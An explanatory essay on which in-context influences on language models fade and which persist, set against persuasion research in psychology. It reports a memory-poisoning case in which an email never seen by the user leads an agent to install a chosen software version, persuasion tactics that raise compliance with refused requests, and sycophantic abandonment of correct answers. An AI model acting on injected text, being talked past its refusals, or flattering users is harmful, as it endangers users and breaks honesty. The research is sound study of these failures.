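# Which kinds of in-context influence on language models fade and which stick

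## How text influences a model, and what it means for the influence to fade

In-context influence is a change in a language model's output that comes from the text it is given rather than from its training. A language model is a program that takes in text, computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who can add to that text can change the output, whether by stating a preference in conversation, putting a false claim on a web page the model reads, or sending an email the model sorts for someone else. Some of these changes disappear within a few exchanges, while others reappear in a new conversation with no visible link to the old one.

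Psychologists have long asked why one person returns to an old opinion within a week of hearing a speech while another keeps the new one for years. Their explanations mostly involve how much thought the listener gave to the arguments and what happened to the listener's doubts about the speaker. These explanations may not apply to models, because the passing of a week has none of the effects on a model that it has on a person.

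### Context and weights

A model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and they store what the model has learned about language and the world. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next output: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. Engineers count this text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once.

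A conversation changes a model's context but not its weights. Developers normally freeze a model after training it, as Downes (2026) notes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on one exception, a model that adjusts some of its own weights. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) built another, described in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, in which a small part of the weights keeps changing while the model runs. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) contrasts read-only use of a model with systems that write information back, either into the weights or into a separate store that later runs can use. A model with fixed weights can keep information for later runs only in such a store.

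A chat still looks continuous to the user because the chat program resends the whole transcript to the model with every new message. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this to test eleven commercial models on about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each request was "stateless", meaning that the model received a complete transcript, answered, and kept nothing. An argument from ten minutes ago affects the next reply only because its words are still in the transcript.

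A model's own earlier replies also influence it. Huang and Zhang planted answers in the transcript that contradicted the model's usual view on a moral question, then asked again without any pressure. The model returned to its usual view only 0.53 times as often as it gave that view in a fresh conversation when the planted answer was a bare verdict, and about 0.4 times as often when the answer included a written rationale. So once a model has stated a new position, the statement itself helps keep the model at that position, separately from the argument that first produced it.

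The passage of time alone doesn't erase a text's influence on a model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that running a finished response through the same model again gave identical readings of its internal activity at every layer, because that activity is a deterministic function of the input tokens. If a user waits a month before sending the next line of a conversation, the model processes the same input it would have had a second later, provided nobody has replaced the model or edited the transcript. The reply may still differ because models usually pick their words partly at random, but the delay doesn't affect it.

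### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design in its study of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. The model generates a request to use a tool, for example to search the web or edit a file. The program carries out the request and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Text can therefore reach an agent from sources its user has never looked at. A session is the stretch of work that shares one running transcript.

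Tool results are bulky, and long sessions outgrow the context window. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes three remedies. Compaction replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary so that the session can continue. Clearing replaces old tool results with a short placeholder, assuming the agent can fetch a document again if it needs it. Fetching the document again would also bring back any influence it had. Saved memory consists of notes that the agent writes to files outside the context and can read later.

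Compaction discards a lot of information by design. In He's demonstration, an agent worked through eight long documents totalling about 329,000 tokens, and the last summary was roughly 2,800 tokens long. It included all three central facts that He checked for, but none of the three obscure figures from the appendix tables. The test was tiny and He chose the items to make the point, but it illustrates how a summary keeps what looks important to the task at the time.

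A new session begins with an empty context window, so the agent carries over only what is in its saved notes. In OpenClaw, these include a file of long-term knowledge and a set of daily notes. Some configurations also add a step before each compaction in which a language model decides which parts of the session to keep permanently. Zhang and colleagues therefore trace lasting influence from exposure to memory to behaviour. In their example, an email that appears to come from a colleague recommends a particular version of some software. The agent processes the email during a background check, the user never opens it, and days later the agent installs that version.

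### Four events in place of a delay

In a study of people, the researcher measures an opinion just after the message and again days or weeks later. "Delay" covers everything that happens to the participant in between, such as forgetting, meeting other messages, or hearing that the source was unreliable. With a model, these are separate events, and a person or program has to cause each one. Where elapsed time seems to affect a model, it does so through a rule that someone has set. For example, OpenClaw can reset a session every day or after a period of inactivity, and its "heartbeat" runs the agent on a schedule to check messages, which adds text to the session while the user is away.

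The mildest event is the arrival of other text. The persuasive passage is still there, word for word, but it lies further back and makes up a smaller share of the whole. Experimenters imitate this with distractor turns, which are unrelated exchanges between the attempt at influence and the final test. Nothing has removed the cause of the change, so any fading has to come from the way the model weighs old text against new. (The same growth of the context can also bring persona drift, a movement of the model's manner and self-description away from the assigned or trained one.)

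A correction also leaves the original passage in place and adds a statement disputing it, as a retraction or rebuttal does for human readers. The model can then draw on both texts.

Compaction is more drastic because it removes the original text, so only what the summary keeps can still affect the model. If compaction treats arguments as it treated the facts in He's demonstration, an agent's conclusion will often remain after the reasons for it, and sometimes the doubts about it, are gone.

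When a session ends, the model loses the whole context. Even a change of stance that held through fifty turns of argument is lost unless a note of it was saved to memory. An ordinary delay in a human study doesn't erase influence this completely. The loss is also easier to reverse in a model, because a single stored sentence can bring the claim into every later session.

This means that researchers who study models, unlike psychologists, can take one transcript and apply each event to it separately, as often as needed, with everything else identical. It also means that saying an influence on a model "lasts" tells readers very little unless we specify which of the four events it outlasted.

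### Measuring what remains

A stance is the position that a person or a model states when asked a question. Models are typically asked to choose between two opposed claims or to give a rating from 0 to 100. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) write a shift in stance as the change from p(y | x, ∅), the probability of answer y to question x with nothing else in the context, to p(y | x, c), the probability of the same answer once some text c has accumulated. They measured the second probability immediately after the text, and they list how long such shifts last among the questions still unexplored.

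Persistence is how much of a change remains after a delay with no new argument about it. Resistance is how well a change holds against a direct counterargument or correction. An influence can last while nothing contradicts its text and still have little resistance. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote false facts into the standing instructions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using the most convincing of twenty prompts for each fact. The model used all but the most blatant of these falsehoods in practical tasks such as writing code. When a second model argued against them over four turns, the first model often gave them up. Falsehoods that the researchers had trained into the weights mostly survived the same debate.

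For persistence, the handiest single figure is the retention ratio, the share of initial changes that are still present after the delay. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials. In 60 of them the model changes its stance at once, and in 45 of those 60 the new stance is still there after a run of unrelated turns. Then

retention ratio = 45 / 60 = 0.75.

The ratio measures what share of the changes lasted, but not how many stances the message changed in the first place. A weak message that changed 8 stances, 6 of which lasted, would also score 0.75, so the ratio has to be reported with the number of initial changes.

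Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) ran trials of this sort in *Persuasion Propagation*. They asked a model for its stance, gave it a one-sentence argument for the other side, asked again, inserted eight unrelated question-and-answer exchanges and asked a last time. If A is the original stance and B the opposite one, A–B–B counts as persisted, A–B–A as faded and A–A–A as no change. Their headline figure is the share of all trials that persisted, which in the worked example would be 45 percent, not 75. The scheme has no category for A–A–B, where the stance changes only after the delay. Researchers would need to look for that pattern to find the sleeper effect, in which a message that was first discounted gains influence over time.

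These figures mean little without a control group, a matching set of trials with no persuasion, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. Huang and Zhang ran every conversation a second time with only the user's pressuring line deleted, and counted the difference between the two rates of change as the effect of that line. In one part of their tests, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 26 percent of the time without any pressure. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses the same logic to define sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model would have answered differently without the user's stated opinion.

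In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano changed its stance in about 80 percent of trials even when no persuasion tactic was used. The change persisted in 52 percent of trials and faded in 29 percent. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would contradict its first one only half the time, so something in the procedure other than the tactic was changing the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change persisted in 87 percent of trials with no tactic and 75 percent with an appeal to authority. Without the no-tactic result, the 75 percent could be mistaken for evidence that the appeal was highly persuasive.

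A control can push the retention ratio in either direction. Say that 20 of 100 control trials change at once and 10 of these stay changed. The persuasion then accounts for 60 − 20 = 40 initial changes and 45 − 10 = 35 lasting ones, which gives 35/40, or 0.88, and the raw figure of 0.75 was too low. If 18 of the 20 had stayed changed, the same sum would give 27/40, or 0.68. (Both sums assume that unprompted changes are as common in the persuaded group as in the control.)

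The control also needs text of a similar length and shape. Jeong and colleagues found that even a neutral conversation beforehand cut the time an agent spent on a web-research task from 83 seconds to 61.

### What a model says, does and represents

A model's stated stance and its behaviour in a task can shift by different amounts. Geng and colleagues measured both, inferring behaviour from the tools and actions a model chose. A model's choice of restaurant, for example, could show support for veganism. After a debate, GPT-5 had shifted on 54.7 percent of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet on 24.9 percent, but their actions had shifted at nearly the same rate, 40.6 percent for GPT-5 and 40.0 percent for Claude. Jeong and colleagues likewise found no reliable link between how readily an agent's stance moved and how much its behaviour changed in a later, unrelated task.

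A changed answer also does not necessarily show a changed belief, since the model may merely be complying with whoever is pressing it. On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang saw one model rework the problem and correct itself, and another abandon correct answers without any written working. Counting changed answers would not distinguish these cases. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when models that write out their reasoning first are under sustained pressure, the reasoning can reach the correct option and the model can still give in to the pressure in its final answer.

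Context also affects the internal activity that researchers use to check whether a model represents a claim as true. They train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by this activity, and then apply it to the claim in question. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted such a probe to Google's Gemma 3 and replayed conversations in which a model comes to claim consciousness or spiritual powers. On questions about the conversation's topic, the probe's classifications flipped, so that it labeled false answers as factual, while its results on basic science facts stayed roughly the same. Conversations that Gemma had not written had the same effect. A science-fiction story, clearly framed as a story, had a much weaker effect, and the researchers suggest that the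 model is playing a role that the conversation cues.

Slocum and colleagues had a similar difficulty, as their standard probe classed most of the prompted falsehoods as true even though the model often dropped those claims when challenged. A probe of the model's internal state while the persuasive text is still in the context is another measure of the text's current effect, and it cannot replace a second measurement after one of the four events.

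## Why some attitude change lasts in people

The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, to explain why some changes of opinion outlast others. In the experiments they reviewed during the 1970s, changes that came from thinking a message through tended to last, while changes that came from something simple, such as an attractive speaker, tended to fade. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out the theory in seven postulates, the last of which concerns how long a change lasts.

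### Two routes to a new attitude

In psychology, an attitude is a person's general evaluation of something, such as a politician, a product or a proposed law. Experimenters usually measure it by asking people to rate their stance on a numbered scale.

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want correct attitudes but don't have time to examine every message. Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message, and it ranges from no thought to a careful check of every argument against what the person already knows. The amount depends on motivation and ability, and both are necessary. People are more motivated when a topic affects them personally, and some enjoy thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. Distraction reduces ability, and knowledge of the topic increases it. A voter who badly wants to evaluate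 a tax reform but can't follow the economics may have to rely on the reputation of whoever proposed it.

In the central route, the listener is motivated and able to think about the arguments, and those thoughts decide the outcome. If they are mostly favourable, and the listener remembers them or now finds them easier to call to mind than the old ones, the attitude moves towards the message. If they are mostly unfavourable, it moves away. In the peripheral route, the listener lacks the motivation or ability, but a cue such as the speaker's expertise, pleasant music or the number of arguments can still shift the attitude. Without such a cue, this listener keeps the old attitude.

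Effort alone doesn't show which route someone took, because the peripheral route can also involve hard thinking. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the material and weighs each answer. The other hasn't studied, and reasons that "a" is seldom right or that "c" has already come up twice. The second student may be working just as hard, but is thinking about examiners' habits rather than the question.

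Petty and Cacioppo argue that the central route produces a more durable attitude because people who weigh arguments return to their existing beliefs on the topic many times, which connects the new material to the old and makes it easier to recall. People who react to a cue may consult those beliefs only once. People who can readily recall their reasons are more likely to report the same attitude next month, to have a reply when someone disputes it, and to act on it. They may also feel surer of an attitude because they know they thought about it. The seventh postulate is therefore that attitudes changed by the central route will persist longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better.

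They add that the comparison only works between people who received the same message and changed their attitudes by the same amount. They also allow that cue-based attitudes can last if the audience meets the cue often enough. Providing that repetition is roughly the purpose of advertising and election posters.

### How experimenters find out which route people took

Researchers can't directly observe whether a person is elaborating, or thinking through a message's arguments, so they vary the quality of the arguments. They write two versions of a message with the same conclusion and the same number of arguments. Before the experiment, a separate group lists its thoughts about a pool of arguments. Arguments that prompt mostly favourable thoughts go into the strong version, and those that prompt mostly objections go into the weak one. People in the experiment were probably weighing the arguments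 if the strong version persuades them much more than the weak one, and probably weren't if the difference is small.

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman used this method with 145 students at the University of Missouri. Every student heard a recording that recommended a compulsory exam before graduation. Half heard that the exam might begin the following year, and half that it would begin in ten years, long after they had left. The recording contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. The experimenters attributed the recording either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

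When the exam might affect the students, strong arguments left their attitudes about 1.1 points more favourable than weak ones, on a scale where one point is roughly the normal spread between students. The expert source added only about 0.1 points. When the exam was ten years away, the gap between strong and weak arguments was about 0.3 points, and the expert source added about 0.7.

The number of arguments students could remember barely correlated with how much they agreed (0.05 for the strong message and −0.09 for the weak one). What they thought of the arguments mattered far more than whether they could repeat them. A language model can repeat an argument exactly for as long as it stays in the context, but that may not show how much the argument has influenced it.

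Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments fixed because people can treat the number itself as a cue. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) describes a 1984 study in which students read three strong arguments for a rise in tuition fees, three weak ones, or all six. Students whose own university was considering the rise judged the arguments on their merits. When the proposal concerned a distant university, students went by the number of arguments and found six more persuasive than three.

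### Chaiken's version

Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model, in the same years. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) distinguishes systematic processing, in which people evaluate the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a rule learned from experience, such as "experts can usually be trusted" or "people agree with people they like". Applying a rule takes less effort but leads to more mistakes, so people can be expected to evaluate the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe heuristic processing as relatively automatic because it requires so little motivation or ability.

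The peripheral route includes Chaiken's heuristics and also cases where people use no rule, such as coming to like a product because its advertisement plays cheerful music. Chaiken's theory gives more attention to what happens when people use a rule and weigh the arguments at the same time. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, gave people a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a more or less credible source. When the task seemed unimportant, credibility alone determined their attitudes. When it seemed important and the message was clear, the arguments alone did. When the task seemed important but the message was ambiguous, the source's credibility could affect how people interpreted the arguments.

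Persistence is harder to predict when a cue affects how people interpret an argument. A reader who trusts the source may interpret an unclear argument generously and think of several supporting points. The reader's attitude began with a cue but is now supported by reasons. Petty and Cacioppo also allow for this kind of biased elaboration, and on either theory such an attitude should last fairly well.

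### Does the thoughtful kind really last longer?

Chaiken directly tested whether attitude change lasts. In her first experiment, 207 students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator, and 183 remained in the analysis. The administrator either praised undergraduates or insulted them, then gave two or six arguments for a position that most students opposed, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should divide its year into trimesters. Half of the students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while the others expected to discuss a different topic. About ten days later an interviewer telephoned them, supposedly for a campus opinion survey, and asked for their views again.

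The table gives the average change of opinion in each group, in points on a 15-point scale.

| Expected to discuss the topic | Communicator | Change at once | Change after about 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Likable | 2.48 | 2.78 |
| Yes | Unlikable | 1.88 | 1.54 |
| No | Likable | 2.59 | 1.65 |
| No | Unlikable | 1.18 | 1.00 |

Only the third group's decline was statistically significant. These students, who had little reason to think about the topic and heard from someone they liked, lost over a third of their initial change. The first group had changed almost as much at the start and lost none of it. This is close to the comparison Petty and Cacioppo ask for, in which two groups change equally by different routes.

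The results fit the theory less well when broken down further. Students who expected to discuss the topic, disliked the administrator and read six arguments should have been persuaded most purely by the arguments, but their average fell from 3.28 to 2.15, also a loss of about a third. Among students who didn't expect a discussion but liked the administrator, those who read two arguments fell from 1.98 to 0.70, while those who read six fell only from 3.16 to 2.53. These subgroups had between 20 and 26 people each, so neither pattern is reliable. Chaiken also found only weak support for the first half of the theory. The administrator's likability had a larger effect on students who didn't expect a discussion, and the number of arguments had a larger effect on those who did, but neither difference was significant in the full analysis. Students also marked a 15-point scale in the laboratory but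 answered on a 5-point scale by telephone, which Chaiken then converted.

Petty and colleagues raised a more basic problem with the experiment. Six arguments can persuade people just because there are many of them, so Chaiken's "argument" condition may have been another cue. Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, had the same problem because it compared five arguments from an unlikable speaker with one from a likable speaker. It also didn't measure attitudes after a delay.

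Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty studied persistence and resistance in 1992 by comparing people with high and low need for cognition. In one experiment, both groups formed similarly favourable attitudes to a product after an advertisement, but the high group's attitudes faded less over the next two days. In the other, both groups accepted a first message and then read one that opposed it, and the low group gave up more of its new attitude. This second result is Petty's main illustration of resistance.

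Need for cognition is an existing trait, which limits what these experiments can prove, because people who enjoy thinking may also have better memories or care more about being consistent. An experiment that changes how much people think, whatever their personality, is better evidence. Haugtvedt and colleagues, in *Consumer Psychology and Attitude Change*, describe one that came close. Students read an editorial about either practical or pleasurable reasons for buying things, and then an advertisement listing the practical benefits of a shampoo. The practical editorial made students pay more attention to the quality of the advertisement's arguments. When those arguments were strong, both groups ended up liking the shampoo equally, but the group that had read the practical editorial changed its mind less after reading strong criticism of it. Haugtvedt and colleagues call the results tentative,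 and the criticism came within the same session, so the study tested resistance but not persistence.

People who resist a counterargument can become even more certain of their original view, but mainly when they have thought carefully about it.

Much of the evidence on behaviour concerns intentions, which are easier to collect. Verplanken (1989), in *Involvement and Need for Cognition as Moderators of Beliefs-Attitude-Intention Consistency*, surveyed 2,439 people in the Netherlands about producing electricity from nuclear power and coal. How closely their intentions followed their attitudes depended on their involvement in the issue and their need for cognition. Verplanken (1991), in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, gave adults of various ages and backgrounds a message about the risks of coal. A credible source helped persuade only those who were unlikely to think carefully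 about the message. Need for cognition was related both to how long the changes lasted and to how well attitudes matched intentions. Priester, Godek and colleagues (2004) cite a series of reviews, including Petty, Haugtvedt and Stephen Smith (1995), for the conclusion that thoughtfully formed attitudes are more likely to guide behaviour.

Researchers have studied credibility for longer than any other cue. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues describe a typical result in which a highly credible source persuades people strongly at first but the effect then decays, while a less credible source has a weaker initial effect that decays little or not at all. This pattern is closely related to the sleeper effect. The advantage of a good reputation can therefore shrink even when the audience learns nothing new about the speaker. In *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior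 Attitudes*, a meta-analysis (a statistical synthesis of many experiments), Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) found that credibility matters more when people have no earlier attitude on the topic, which is also when they have least to check the message against.

### Objections and failed replications

Critics say that the elaboration likelihood model can accommodate any result, because a single variable can play several roles. Petty lists the roles of emotion as an example. When people think little about a message, a good mood can make them feel better about whatever it recommends. When they think a moderate amount, mood can change how much they think. When they think a lot, a good mood can make pleasant consequences seem more likely, or serve as evidence itself. Mood could increase persuasion, reduce it or have no effect, and a researcher could pick the role that fits after seeing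 the data.

Defenders reply that the amount of elaboration determines which roles a variable can play, so researchers who fix or measure elaboration beforehand make predictions that can turn out wrong. In the Missouri experiment, students could have relied more on the expert's reputation when the exam affected them, but they did so when the exam did not affect them. The reply is weaker when people think hard, because a variable can then play several roles. One is to change how much people trust their own thoughts about the message, which Petty calls thought confidence. When students nodded their heads while listening to strong arguments, supposedly to test the headphones, they trusted their favourable thoughts more and were more persuaded. With weak arguments, nodding made them trust their objections more and lowered persuasion. These experiments are clever and their results are coherent,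 but each new role makes it harder to predict what a given variable will do.

A second charge is that the definition of a strong argument is circular. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) relays the complaint that strong arguments persuade attentive people by definition. If researchers choose arguments by the favourable thoughts they produce, it's no surprise that these arguments persuade people who think about them. The circularity also matters in practice, because the theory doesn't help a writer compose a strong argument. But the complaint is much weaker against the claim about persistence, because choosing arguments by people's immediate reactions doesn't determine how much of the attitude will remain ten days later.

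Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) question whether there are two routes to persuasion. In their view, people treat both arguments and a speaker's credentials as evidence for a conclusion. The two look different in experiments because the arguments are usually long and come late, while the credentials are a short phrase near the beginning. A long account of someone's qualifications takes effort to evaluate and can persuade in the same way as an argument. If they are right, how long an attitude change lasts should depend on how much thought the evidence received, not on whether it concerned the speaker or the issue. This is a serious problem for anyone who compares a one-line appeal to authority with a paragraph of reasons and attributes the difference to the kind of influence.

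The best-known failed replication concerns need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported in 1983 that argument quality makes more difference to people who are high in it. Ebersole and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the test with about 2,700 students at 20 sites and another sample online. Strong arguments again persuaded people more than weak ones, but need for cognition did not detectably change the size of the gap. Petty and Cacioppo objected that the replication had used shorter messages and a shortened questionnaire. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017), in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications*, then ran the Many Labs procedure alongside one they considered better, and found the original effect only with the second.

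An effect that disappears when the messages get shorter is less general than textbooks imply. Neither study measured attitudes after a delay, so the dispute isn't directly about whether attitude change lasts. It does affect how strong the evidence from the 1992 experiments is, because they used the same trait to separate people who elaborate from people who don't.

### Decay outside the laboratory

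Most of these experiments used students, and the delays were short. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had thousands of Americans read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or none. Readers moved about half a point towards the writer's position on a seven-point scale, and a good part of the shift remained a month later.

Two recent studies tested whether people stay persuaded after a conversation with a language model. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction hadn't shrunk two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in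 *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied political opinions in Britain, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models. Among the participants recontacted a month later, roughly two fifths of the initial effect remained.

Both sets of conversations were full of facts and arguments, so the effect of argument-based persuasion can apparently last in full or shrink by more than half. The topics may explain part of the difference. A specific answer to a person's own evidence for a conspiracy theory may go unchallenged for months, while someone with a new opinion about public spending hears opposing arguments in the news almost every day. Decay measured in ordinary life therefore combines forgetting with the effect of opposing arguments. None of the three studies compared arguments with a bare cue, such as an endorsement, that had the same initial effect, so they show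 how long the effect of arguments can last but not whether it lasts longer than the effect of an endorsement.

### Predictions for language models

The human research gives two predictions that researchers can test on models. If a paragraph of reasons and a bare appeal to expert opinion change a model's stance equally often, more of the argument-based changes should remain after the same number of distractor turns. Those changes should also affect the model's actions more. For example, an agent persuaded by reasons to prefer one supplier should order from it more often than an agent told only that experts prefer it.

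The reasons for expecting this are weaker for models than for people. Part of Petty and Cacioppo's explanation is that people forget, and well-connected reasons are easier to recall. A model that still has the full transcript has lost neither the argument nor the cue. The most likely counterpart to elaboration is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because this text stays in the context. That would fit Huang and Zhang's finding that a planted answer held better with a rationale attached. But the exam analogy applies here too, since a long chain of reasoning may be about the issue or about what the user seems to want to hear.

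A fair test therefore needs strong and weak versions of the same argument, to check whether the quality of the reasons affects the model. It also needs cues and arguments of equal length, because a paragraph of reasons takes up more of the context than the words "experts agree" and could have a longer-lasting effect for that reason alone.

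## Which arguments and cues move a model at first exposure

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's exam experiment needs little alteration to work on a language model. The four versions of the message again combine strong or weak arguments with an expert or an inexpert source. If s(argument, source) is the share of trials in which the model switches sides, then

effect of the arguments = s(strong, expert) − s(weak, expert)

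effect of the source = s(strong, expert) − s(strong, inexpert)

Suppose a model switches in 60 percent of trials with strong arguments from an expert, 25 percent with weak arguments from the expert, and 55 percent with strong arguments from an inexpert source. Weakening the arguments lowers the rate by 35 points, while changing the source lowers it by 5, so the model is responding mainly to the arguments. If the 25 and the 55 were swapped, it would be responding mainly to the source.

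The elaboration likelihood model predicts that more thinking will increase the effect of argument quality and reduce the effect of peripheral cues. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls for a related experiment on both people and models, in which researchers control which route the target uses to process a message.

### Written reasoning as a stand-in for thought

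Users can often switch a model's written reasoning on or off or limit its length, which gives experimenters a crude way to vary elaboration. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of six cognitive biases, used limits of 0, 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, though a model may write less than its limit allows. Two of the models had no way to turn reasoning off, so the study used related models for the 0-token condition, and any difference between that condition and the others could come from the change of model rather than the reasoning. Longer reasoning also may not include more thought about the arguments.

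*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes a model harder to persuade. A second model argued for a wrong option on factual multiple-choice questions that the first model had answered correctly. Switching on reasoning lowered the rate at which the first model adopted the wrong answer. The rate fell by 3.4 percentage points on average when the first model received only the second model's message, and by 10.4 points when it also received the reasoning behind the message. Asking a non-reasoning model to think step by step also lowered the rate slightly, but by less than switching on reasoning did.

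This looks like elaboration, but every argument in this part of the study was for a falsehood, so the reasoning may instead have helped the model work out the right answer again or made it more resistant to any argument. To show that a model is weighing arguments, an experiment would also need good arguments for true answers, which reasoning should make more persuasive.

Zhao and colleagues also varied argument quality by replacing the persuading model's reasoning with other text. The messages succeeded 46.3 percent of the time with no reasoning and 65.8 percent with the real reasoning. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the success rate to 62.3 percent and random tokens raised it to 61.6 percent, so length alone produced about four fifths of the gain. Repeating the conclusion over and over worked better than the real reasoning, at 70.9 percent.

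The content still had some effect, since substituting a different model's reasoning about the same question lowered success to 32.4 percent, well below the rate with no reasoning. Reasoning that didn't fit the conclusion seems to have reduced success, while reasoning that did fit added little. Petty's students were similarly swayed by quantity when the tuition rise concerned a distant university.

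Reasoning models also respond to social cues. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of influence, including authority, scarcity and shared identity, which were popularised by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. The study covered 126,000 conversations in which three reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received requests that they often refuse. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone. The models complied at least partly in 35.3 percent of control conversations and 51.3 percent of persuasive ones, and all seven principles raised the rate. The models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning.

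An earlier study by the same group found a much larger rise, from 33.4 to 72.1 percent, in GPT-4o mini, which doesn't write out reasoning. But the request also differed, so reasoning may not explain why the newer effect is smaller. Complying is also different from changing stance, because a model can do what someone asks without changing its answer to any question of fact or value. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, likewise treat obeying a harmful medical order as a separate failure from inventing facts.

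### Exchanging the sources' track records

A source's past accuracy is a better cue than its job title, because it is real evidence about whether to believe the source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured how much this evidence affects a model's choices. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about something such as an object's location or a delivery schedule. In the central test, one source's earlier reports had proved correct 7 times out of 8 and the other's 4 times out of 8. The model had to choose between their current claims, A and B. The researchers then exchanged the two track records, left everything else alone, and asked again in a fresh context. The history-swap measure is

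P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record).

A score of 0 means swapping the records made no difference overall, and 100 percentage points means the model always sided with the source that had the better record. The researchers also asked the model, in separate requests, which source had the better record, to distinguish a model that couldn't identify the better source from one that could but chose as if it couldn't.

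They tested 13 models, sending each one 48 requests per scenario. The table shows the results for eight of them on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The Qwen models come from Alibaba, Grok from xAI and Kimi from Moonshot. The first column of figures shows percentages, and the rest show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Recognises the better source | History swap | Independence | Event time | Text order |
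|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

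All eight models in the table recognised the better source almost every time, yet their history-swap scores range from 0 to 100. The five models left out are smaller, and most were also worse at recognising the better source.

A bit of arithmetic shows how large the effect could reasonably be. Take the records at face value, and suppose that A and B are the only possibilities and equally likely to begin with. If A's source has the better record, the odds in favour of A are (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1. A model that has to pick one should therefore pick A every time, and B every time after the exchange, for a score of 100. Eight reports make a short record, and Zhang and colleagues don't score these choices as right or wrong. Still, it's hard to defend a score of 0 when nothing else relevant separates the two sources. (A score of 100 says nothing about confidence, since a model that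 leaned only slightly towards the better source every time would get it too.)

In the scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B identified the better source correctly both times, the swap effect was still 0.7 points, so failure to recognise that source doesn't explain the low scores. But the model often got details of the records wrong. It gave both exact counts in only 54.5 percent of cases, and in the main scenarios it never recognised that two equal records were equal.

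Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with written reasoning switched off and the commercial models with their providers' usual settings, so some of the difference between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol could come from reasoning rather than training.

### What the models used instead

The other columns show which information did affect choices. "Independence" is the change when reports come from separate original observations rather than a single shared one. It affected the choices of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 far more than the track records did. Both models also responded more to new evidence than to repetition, and the gap was larger for GPT-5.4. Repeating a report moved GPT-5.4's choices by 3 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 17, while replacing a shared observation with a separate one moved GPT-5.4's by 75 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 27.

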